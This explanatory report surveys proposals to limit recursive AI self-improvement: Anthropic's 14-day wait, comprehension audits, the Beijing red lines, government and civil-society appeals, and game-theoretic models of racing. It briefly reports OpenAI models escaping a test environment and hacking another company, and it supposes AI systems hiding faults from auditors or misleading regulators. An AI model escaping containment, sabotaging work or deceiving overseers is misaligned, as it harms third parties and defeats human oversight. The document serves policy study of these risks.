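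Anthropic set the first concrete limit on the self-improvement loop on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. He also moved the start of the next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January.

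A 14-day wait is short compared with the work it might allow time for, since METR's assessment took 11 weeks. The self-improvement loop also continues during the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every two months, its capability researchers would have to use the second-best model about a quarter of the time, and would lose only the difference between the two models.

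The exemption creates a further difficulty because a better method for making a model follow instructions may count as alignment research, but it also makes the model more useful for building the next one. Tech Trenches objects that the company draws this line itself, and that outsiders can't verify the delay to pretraining because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing, so the postponement was not entirely new.

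### Comprehension audits

A threshold for the pace of research doesn't measure whether people still understand the research. One company might double its pace while its researchers understand every important change, and a slower company might approve work that nobody has read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing this understanding directly and stopping the work when people lack it, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

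They give several reasons to think it is weakening. Anthropic classed more than 90 percent of its research and development work in August as at least a collaboration with AI. By definition, a person must supervise, correct and approve a task that Claude "leads", but need not understand it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, placed the company at the third step of a scale of AI adoption and moving towards the fourth, where "the loop is fully closed" and people monitor by exception.

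In randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had risen while human reviewers commented less per line. Review comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since clean code needs fewer.

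An audit starts when independent auditors choose a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It may consist of one experiment or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did. The contributors then meet the auditors for something like the oral defence of a thesis, without AI assistance. The required depth varies:

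- They need a thorough understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process they followed.
- They need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of the results.
- They need only the industry's usual understanding of what goes on inside the model and why it behaves as it does.

The responsible people must cover all the key aspects between them, though no one person has to know everything. If they fail, they stop developing the contribution, and the company holds any release that depends on it until they have corrected the failure. They can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards.

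Suppose three researchers ask a group of agents to find a better mixture of training data. The agents run 300 experiments, discard 40 as faulty and recommend a mixture that raises mathematics scores. In the audit, the researchers can explain the design and the headline result, but none of them knows why the agents discarded the 40 runs. They fail the audit because those runs might have shown that the new mixture makes the model less honest. The team has to find out why the agents discarded them before anyone trains a model on the mixture. It does not have to explain how the mixture changed the model's internal workings, because nobody in the field can.

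The audit has a clearer failure condition than Anthropic's threshold. Companies already publish figures on how much work AI does and how often people intervene, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stated a level at which these figures would trigger a limit. Audits also slow development when agents produce more than people can absorb, because more audits fail until people catch up. A company with better tools for explaining its work could go faster.

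The chance of catching a problem depends on how common it is. If nobody properly understands a tenth of a company's contributions, 20 audits chosen at random would include at least one of these with a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. But if a single contribution in a thousand hides a serious fault, the same 20 audits have only a 2 percent chance of selecting it. Auditors can improve these odds by concentrating on important work. Even so, the method is much better suited to finding a general decline in understanding than to finding one act of sabotage.

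The researchers could also prepare by having an AI system brief them the night before. They would learn from this, but if the system had hidden a fault, its briefing might hide the fault too. The auditors face a similar temptation to rely on AI, since they have to review hundreds of agent runs before they can ask good questions. The standard for a model's inner workings is also low. This is unavoidable at present, but errors in values could build up there from one generation to the next, so a team could pass every audit and still train a model whose values had drifted. The proposal is therefore a supplement to tests of the models themselves, which is how Bodkin and colleagues present it.

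A narrow threshold of this kind may also miss the broader danger. For example, researchers could fully understand a series of changes that together made AI progress much too fast for everyone else. The paper cites a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but several doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One of them said that the more concrete the line, the further it gets from the worry about an intelligence explosion.

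### The company as its own judge

A company judging whether it has met its own threshold has more information than an outsider would. Anthropic could declare its threshold met based on what it expected, because it had unreleased models and forecasts for the next ones. A regulator who relied on public benchmarks would have found out later, and METR knew as much as it did only because Anthropic gave it access. A company can also change its own practices within days, without waiting for a legislature.

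However, Anthropic has a great deal to gain from the loop it is supposed to limit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the share-offering documents to mean that the company's core plan is to "close the loop" and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the founders did tell investors that safe development might require slower growth in capabilities, especially when AI systems drive that growth. But the people who would decide when to slow down would also bear the losses from doing so.

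A company is likely to be less candid about reaching a threshold if the consequences are severe. Under the old pledge, a company that admitted it had reached one might have had to stop work, which gave it a strong reason to find that it had not. Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic could declare its threshold met under version 3.0 because this committed it to more monitoring and security but no pause. Dropping the pledge may therefore have made the declaration more honest while reducing what it required of the company.

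Mowshowitz had predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. In November Anthropic did neither, which counts in its favour. But Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's newsroom or policy page two days after the filing. The clearest statement of the crossing was in a document for investors, where a false claim carries legal risk.

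Anthropic could submit to outside judgement without publishing the research methods it wants to protect. It could give an auditor the planned start date of each training run in advance, and the date each new model becomes available for capability research. The auditor could then confirm a six-week delay or a 14-day wait without revealing anything that would help a rival go faster. To judge whether a doubling has occurred, an auditor would need much deeper access and the right to publish its conclusion even if the company disagreed.

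## Calls for an international limit on recursive self-improvement

On 10 and 11 March 2024, more than two years before Anthropic reported to investors on its own threshold, scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a limit on recursive self-improvement for every developer in every country. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western researchers. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for research on neural networks, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists. On the second day, the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International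 Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the officials were enthusiastic.

### What the Beijing statement would forbid

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), scientists proposed five red lines, the first of which was that AI systems should not "be able to" copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. The others would forbid AI systems from gaining undue power, giving substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or consistently misleading designers and regulators about whether they might cross one of the other four lines.

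The words "be able to" set a strict standard, because a system that could improve itself unaided would violate it even if it had never tried. A developer could comply by building a model without that ability or, more plausibly, by denying the model access to its own weights and training code.

The scientists required assistance as well as approval, so a manager's signature alone would not be enough. The statement sets no minimum for assistance and doesn't specify whether one approval can cover a year of changes. Anthropic's engineers approve and help with a great deal of AI-written work, which puts the company well within the limit on a generous reading, but on a strict reading compliance would depend on what the engineers did for each change.

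In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises a different difficulty with the wording when he asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. He is sceptical of the whole idea, arguing that agents that are all copies of one model tend to converge on the same tasks, and that a closed system of them could degenerate like a microphone too near its own speaker. The Beijing scientists avoided most of the problem of defining a self by extending the line to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it covers an AI that trains a separate successor, which a ban on self-modifying code would miss.

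They also proposed a way to enforce the red lines. Each country would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. Access to world markets would depend on whether a country's rules met global standards, as judged by an international audit. The scientists also wanted reliable tests in place before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing a line.

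That last condition has not been met for self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much of companies' research was automated, how much computing power companies gave to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in their models came from AI's ideas.

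*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) took up the proposed red line as a response to dangers that official bodies had already identified. The American and British AI safety institutes, for example, had warned of agents that help develop AI systems specialised for causing harm. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the scientists at the fifth session of the Dialogues prioritised cyberattacks and biological weapons, and named loss of control over autonomous systems among the challenges ahead. A separate campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments in September 2025 to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

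### What governments and campaigners asked for in September 2026

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" he asked (Katanich, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026). He wanted the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to agree on things the technology should never be allowed to do (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A week later he called for limits on recursive self-improvement.

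Two weeks after Türk's first speech, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal from heads of state and government. The appeal, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatories at its launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya and Singapore, and three were foreign ministers. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

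The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

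Their text doesn't mention self-improvement. Its closest references are the phrase about capability thresholds and a remark that leading scientists and executives fear development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the text specifies no threshold and is not binding. It also doesn't openly suggest a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

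The request for testing before deployment may have the same gap as staged release, because a company could use an untested model internally to build its successor. A future institution could close the gap by counting internal use as deployment, but the 22 leaders didn't ask for that.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The leaders' text had called for compulsory tests without mentioning recursive self-improvement, but OpenAI addressed it directly, writing that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely" (Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'*). The company suggested shared measurements of progress towards self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. These would be technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει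 διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expressly did not want licensing, compulsory testing before release or approval of models.

On 24 September, three civil-society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they also welcomed the leaders' appeal, which by their count more than 27 heads of state and government had signed. The groups wrote that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits, and that governments should use those limits to establish a common threshold that an independent party verifies.

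They added three demands:

1. Governments should clarify who is liable for harm and give an independent authority the power to enforce the rules. Developers would have to demonstrate to it that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including for internal deployment.
2. Independent auditors, not companies, should decide what to test and which incidents to investigate, and should be free to publish what they find.
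3. Companies should report and investigate serious incidents quickly and in public, and governments should be able to respond internationally, with shutdown mechanisms if necessary.

By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. The first demand would close the gap over internal deployment, and the second would have prevented a company from redacting an assessment as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's. The central request is much less developed. The groups gave no figure for the common threshold, and the companies' own limits are too far apart to provide one, since OpenAI's is set at a fivefold speedup and Anthropic's at a doubling. The groups also gave no test for "until it can be done safely", so a company could claim to have met that condition as soon as its own evaluations found no problems, while a cautious regulator might never agree.

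The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI think tank and one of the signatories, replied separately to the heads of government. In *We must pressure AI companies*, FLI's policy director, Brakel (2026), called the proposed institution an excellent first step. He also asked countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe, and to invest in hardware verification, technology built around the chips that would let outsiders check compliance with a future agreement between China and the United States. He added that countries must not give AI companies a "liability shield" in return for accepting inspectors.

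Over the next two months, FLI went from asking for a limit on recursive self-improvement to calling for a halt. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it publicised a statement condemning the company. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. In Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wrote that Anthropic "should immediately stop the drive for RSI" and push for binding laws that would require its competitors to stop as well.

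The requests compare as follows:

| Who asked | Names self-improvement? | What should happen to it | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | None without human approval and assistance | National regulators, under an international audit |
| Heads of state and government, 21 September 2026 | No | Nothing specific | Independent evaluators, and possibly an international institution |
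| OpenAI, 21 September 2026 | Yes | No fully autonomous version until it is safe | National governments, if they adopt the standards |
| Civil-society groups, 24 September 2026 | Yes | A limit until it is safe | An independent authority and auditors |
| FLI, 28 September 2026 | Yes | An immediate limit until research makes it safe | Binding oversight, later supported by hardware verification |
| FLI's president, 18 November 2026 | Yes | A halt at Anthropic, then by law at its competitors | Legislators |

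Neither country at the technical frontier signed the leaders' appeal, which weakens it considerably. President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation, according to El Cronista's *UN*, a report on a conference that AI Safety Connect held in New York that week. Nick Moës of The Future Society offered one answer at the conference, arguing that strict rules in one place spread to others because training a frontier model costs too much for companies to build a separate version for each jurisdiction.

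His argument works for products but works badly for a self-improvement loop, because a model that a company uses only for its own research never enters the stricter market. The Beijing scientists' plan would reach further, since a country could refuse a company's products because of what the home government allowed in the company's laboratories.

### Where a line could fall

All these proposals depend on a definition of recursive self-improvement, and the companies don't agree on one. Some apply the term to any contribution by AI to improving a model, and others only to AI that does so fully autonomously, according to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, so a limit on any AI contribution would put the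 whole industry in violation. A limit on only fully autonomous improvement would for now forbid nothing that anyone is known to be doing, since Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that set its own research agenda or designed its own successor.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, is trying to find a line between the two. It began the project on 11 August 2026, in partnership with FLI and with a grant of $875,000 (Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026)). It plans to identify risk thresholds that people can act on, and ways to monitor systems and issue warnings. IST says there is broad agreement on the need for a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like" (Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*).

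Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, wants to distinguish ordinary AI development from recursive self-improvement and identify the configurations that need stronger safeguards (Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*). Classifying configurations is better than classifying models because the same model can be used in very different ways. It might suggest changes to training code that an engineer reads and accepts. If it had permission to edit the code and start the training run itself, it would be part of a much tighter loop. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki require any claim of autonomous self-improvement to specify how much humans are involved and at what points in the process.

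In an intermediate case, a manager approves the goal of making the next model better at mathematics. Agents then choose the experiments, settle on a training recipe and start the final run. Engineers test the new model about a month after the approval. This probably violates the limit as worded in Beijing, because the process has explicit human approval but seems to involve little human assistance.

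A five-level scale could replace the single line. Duan and colleagues proposed one in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper posted on 10 September 2026, before any peer review. People lead the work at the lower levels. At higher levels, AI systems find their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and at the top level they improve their own method of self-improvement (Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*). The agents in the example would be in the upper part of the scale because they decided how to fix a weakness, but below the top level because their method of fixing weaknesses did not change.

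The scale measures how much the AI decides, not how powerful it is, which is a serious drawback for a law. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on agents that control robots, places its own system at the first three levels, although the underlying model never changes. It also describes MetaSkill-Evolve, in which agents improve their skills in a fast loop and a "meta-skill" in a slower one. As the scale is worded, a modest experiment of that kind could rank near the top, above a company whose researchers chose every direction for the world's strongest model. A rule would need a second condition, such as the amount of computing power involved, which the Beijing scientists proposed as the test for what developers must register.

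Two outside experts doubt, for different reasons, that reaching the top of the scale will ever be a clear event. Peter Bentley of University College London calls the idea that AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. If he is right, a ban at the fifth level would have no effect for a long time. Kayla Blomquist of Oxford observes that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people. This is the greater problem for a treaty, which would have to set its limit at some point in that gradual handover.

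### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional, distinguishes weak recursion, in which AI is an input to better AI, from strong recursion, in which AI builds its successor on its own. He thinks governments should set the limit close to strong recursion. He also thinks nothing has ever achieved strong recursion, including humans, who pass on knowledge to their children but don't design their children's brains.

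He writes that handing control of AI development to AI would be a bad idea however useful it was, and he supports laws and norms worldwide to keep people in control "not just in name but in actual fact". But he objects to rules against weak recursion, for three reasons.

1. Weak recursion is normal. Software engineers use software to write software, and AI researchers have used AI in their work for years. A rule against using AI to improve AI would forbid much of what they already do.
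2. Most of the dangerous abilities it speeds up are also useful. A system that designs chemicals could help a poisoner or produce a new material. One that finds flaws in software finds flaws that were already there, and that a hostile state may already know about.
3. Safety depends on it. Every frontier company relies on AI to monitor its agents, improve its security, and do research on alignment and on the inner workings of models. Without that help, Ball expects the path to safe AI to be far harder and perhaps impossible.

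The third argument is the most persuasive because it appeals to the campaigners' own goal. The campaigners could reply that a rule might exempt safety research, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does, though Ball notes that such research can also improve capabilities.

Ball and the civil-society groups agree on more than their language suggests. Both want independent evaluators inside the largest companies, public disclosure of worrying incidents, audits and strict security. They disagree about whether the self-improvement loop is dangerous before people lose control of it. Ball concedes that weak recursion, in which people still direct every project, could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and could significantly raise the risks of the strongest systems. Someone who mainly fears that checking will fall behind has reason to want a limit at that stage.

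His distinction is also harder to apply than the two definitions imply. In the example of the manager and the mathematics model, the agents planned and carried out almost everything, but a person set the goal. Ball suspects that people likewise defined most of the well-specified tasks on which Anthropic's models improved in METR's result, and he counts this as evidence of weak recursion. By that reasoning, a company's work could count as weak recursion as long as somebody wrote the first instruction, even if nobody understood the rest, though this would hardly be control "in actual fact". A law based on his distinction would have to define practical control, perhaps with something like the comprehension audits that Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose.

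### What 25 AI researchers thought of red lines

A year before the September statements, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 people who work on AI about the idea of a red line. The interviews, reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. Some questions referred directly to the Beijing statement. The interviewers asked whether a treaty against AIs copying or improving themselves autonomously would be good or bad, and what could go wrong.

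Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people worried that it would amplify other dangers, and in 17 they worried that progress would move faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, though people expressed doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews.

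The sample can't support a claim about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about one in seven, took part. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations and contacts made during a training programme for AI safety research, which could have favoured people who were already worried. Even if the sample had been random, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 61 to 91 percent. One person devised the categories, no second coder tested them, and a Claude model helped sort participants' positions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a lower count of 14, which appears to come from the same interviews, so the total seems to depend a good deal on how one sorts the answers.

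FLI goes well beyond such evidence when its November release claims that "experts agree" the rush towards self-improvement will rapidly create systems people cannot control. Many of the 25 feared this, but they disagreed about how soon AI might improve itself and what would limit it. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers see recent progress firsthand, but their employers depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. Universities reward criticism, and one doctoral student said that talking about an intelligence explosion there could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

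Their alarm did not translate into support for red lines, on which they were split. Even the supporters saw problems, of three kinds.

The first difficulty is specifying the limit, since a precise measure can miss the runaway process people fear. If governments forbade any model that can reproduce 80 percent of a set of published AI experiments without help, a company could stop training at 79 percent. Another might reach 80 percent with a model that copies experiments well but is very bad at inventing new ones. A third could build a dangerous loop from several models that each score 60 percent. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would cover the right danger, but nobody could say exactly when a company had broken it.

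The second problem is verification. A researcher at a frontier company thought it would be "a nightmare" to get developers to prove they were following such rules. Almost anything might count as self-improvement, even an adjustment to the compiler that turns a program into machine instructions. Some participants thought enforcement would need authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Secrecy would also make verification harder. Half of the 20 people who gave a clear view on this expected companies to keep for themselves any models that could speed up AI research. FLI's hardware verification might reveal how many chips a company was using for a training run, but it would be less help in finding out whether a person or an agent had thought of the run.

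The third is timing. If governments set a line too early, they may forbid useful work for no gain. One company researcher predicted that a near-term threshold might be "not that big of a deal" when AI reached it, and that the rule would look silly in hindsight. If governments set the line too late, it will be useless when they need it. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is close to the strongest argument for them. A crude rule will sometimes stop the wrong thing, but it gives a company under pressure less room to argue its way around it.

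Some of the sceptics preferred transparency, and proposed requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research and to let outsiders see more of how they use their models internally. Field and colleagues write in their summary that almost all participants favoured such measures, but only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. A person can easily want both, since a government would need reports on automation to choose a sensible threshold and to tell when a company had crossed it. Those reports would supply the figures that Sarma and colleagues found missing.

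Transparency alone has since been partly tried. Anthropic published the share of its work led by AI, gave METR access and, on 2 November 2026, warned investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for accelerated research. The public learned far more than anyone outside the company had known a year earlier. But no government had decided beforehand how it would respond to such disclosures, and the self-improvement loop continued under rules Anthropic had written for itself.

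## Whether rivals can hold back together

A company that fears its own self-improvement loop may keep it running because a rival would otherwise pull ahead. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause. The game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) examines this reasoning in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* with a model of two players, who could be companies or countries. Each chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement.

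### When each process adds its own risk

A player who starts the process gains a benefit of 1, but the process also does expected damage r to each player. Expected damage is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the size of the loss, so a 1 percent chance of losing something worth 150 times the benefit gives r = 1.5. If both players start, each suffers expected damage of 2r. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

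| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A holds back | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A gets 1 − 2r by starting and −r by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1 − r by starting and 0 otherwise. In both cases starting changes A's result by 1 − r, so it pays whenever r is below 1, whatever B does. But when both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is better than nothing only if r is below 1/2. This gives three ranges:

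- Below 1/2, both start and both are better off for it. At r = 1/4, each gains 1/2.
- Between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting but both would prefer that neither did. At r = 3/4, each loses 1/2.
- Above 1, nobody should start. At r = 3/2, a player who starts alone loses 1/2, and one who joins a rival loses 2 instead of 3/2.

In this version of the game, a company that puts r above 1 therefore can't use its rivals as an excuse, because starting would hurt the company itself.

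### When a second process adds no risk

Conitzer then considers the opposite extreme, in which self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. In that case, two processes are no more dangerous than one.

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − r, 1 − r | 1 − r, −r |
| A holds back | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

If B starts, the damage will come whatever A does, so A is better off by 1 if it starts too, however large r is. If B holds back, A gains by starting only when r is below 1. When r is above 1, each player does best by doing what the other does. "Nobody starts" and "both start" are then both equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. At r = 3/2, each player loses 1/2 if both start, but a player that holds back alone loses 3/2.

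Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both commit to it. Conitzer finds it closer to the argument people give for starting, that the other side will do it anyway. He also finds it odd, because the safe option here is to do nothing, so he offers a different story.

In Conitzer's example, two people who like candles rent the two halves of a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a candle in either half will burn down the whole house. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but if the neighbour is going to light candles anyway, giving them up doesn't protect the house. Conitzer's best explanation for how they got into this situation is habit. They used to light tiny, harmless candles, and when only large ones were available, each still expected the other to carry on. AI companies may likewise expect one another to press ahead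 with self-improvement because they always pressed ahead with less ambitious methods.

How much trust a player needs depends on r. If A thinks B will start with probability p, holding back costs A an expected rp, and starting costs r − 1. Holding back is therefore better when

p < 1 − 1/r

At r = 3/2, A should hold back only if the chance that B starts is below a third, but at r = 10, A should do so even if that chance is 85 percent. People who fear a very large disaster therefore have reason to hold back even when a rival will probably start.

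Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his two extremes. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the same reasoning gives four ranges:

| Value of r | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Both start, and both gain |
| 2/3 to 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1 to 2 | Stag Hunt |
| Above 2 | Nobody should start |

The distinction matters for policy because it affects whether a promise to hold back is enough. In a Stag Hunt, a player who believes the other's promise has no reason to break its own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by breaking its promise even when it trusts the other to keep theirs, so an agreement needs penalties.

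### What the model leaves out

Both players in the model agree on r. Suppose instead that A estimates r at 3/4 and B estimates it at 3/2. If risks add up, A starts and B holds back, but B still expects to lose 3/2. If a second process adds no risk, B does better by starting too. In both cases, the less worried player exposes both to the danger.

The model also has no winner's advantage. Conitzer gives each player no benefit from the other's process and notes that a different value would not affect his argument. That holds for a side effect that a player feels whether or not it has started its own process, but a player can avoid being left behind by starting. Suppose that risks add up, and that a player who starts alone gains an extra w while the other loses w. Each player then does better by starting whenever r is below 1 + w. With w = 2, the Prisoner's Dilemma extends from r = 1/2 to r =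 3. At r = 3/2, where neither player had a reason to start without the advantage, both now start and each loses 2.

In reality, there may be no single moment when a company starts. Conitzer calls the button in his model a convenient abstraction and suggests that people could make the decision sharp by defining a clear red line. Companies face the choice again with every new AI model, and repetition can make cooperation stable even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side can threaten to resume if the other does. This works only if each side can see what the other has done.

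Finally, r is fixed, but much of the case for slowing down is that time can reduce it. If two years of safety work lowered r from 3/4 to 1/4, a race that would have hurt both players would instead benefit both.

### A working group on when to proceed

The hardest number to supply is r, as Conitzer found at a FAR.AI event in October 2026. His working group had to specify when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and its leader wanted a list of concrete, achievable conditions. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The rest were all sceptical but spent two sessions filling in a spreadsheet.

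They ended up with many very different conditions. One was to make computer systems harder to attack. Another was to understand deeply how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. A third, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, was to make sure the resulting AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe.

He believes the members disagreed because they had different futures in mind, and he describes three:

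1. AI remains mostly in the digital world but becomes far better at tasks such as hacking and proving theorems.
2. AI acts in the physical world on its own, perhaps running factories that build robots, but people can still follow its reasoning.
3. AI thinks in terms that people cannot grasp. Asking them for guidance would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Better computer security would help a lot in the first future and very little in the third. The group also had trouble defining recursive self-improvement. People might still approve every step but just follow the AI's recommendations. Conitzer compares them to judges who hesitate to overrule a computer's "high-risk" label when deciding on bail.

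Conitzer's condition for proceeding is that people first learn to think coherently about these outcomes. He doubts that companies can avoid this by handing alignment research to AI, because building the system that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did. If he is right, two governments could both want to avoid disaster and still fail to agree on what would make it safe to proceed.

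### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the ability to brake if necessary, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* puts it, but did not ask for a pause.

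The letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, some signatories described a Prisoner's Dilemma. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that individual companies and countries have an interest in going as fast as possible, even if a slower pace would be better for humanity. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

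John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the letter for a different reason. He thought it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. This could be enough to change what players do in a Stag Hunt, where each holds out only because they doubt the others, though it would change nothing in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

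The signatories disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the broad support partly to the decision to ask for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of who would accept a particular limit.

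### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
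2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In Conitzer's terms, waiting is meant to lower r before anyone starts.

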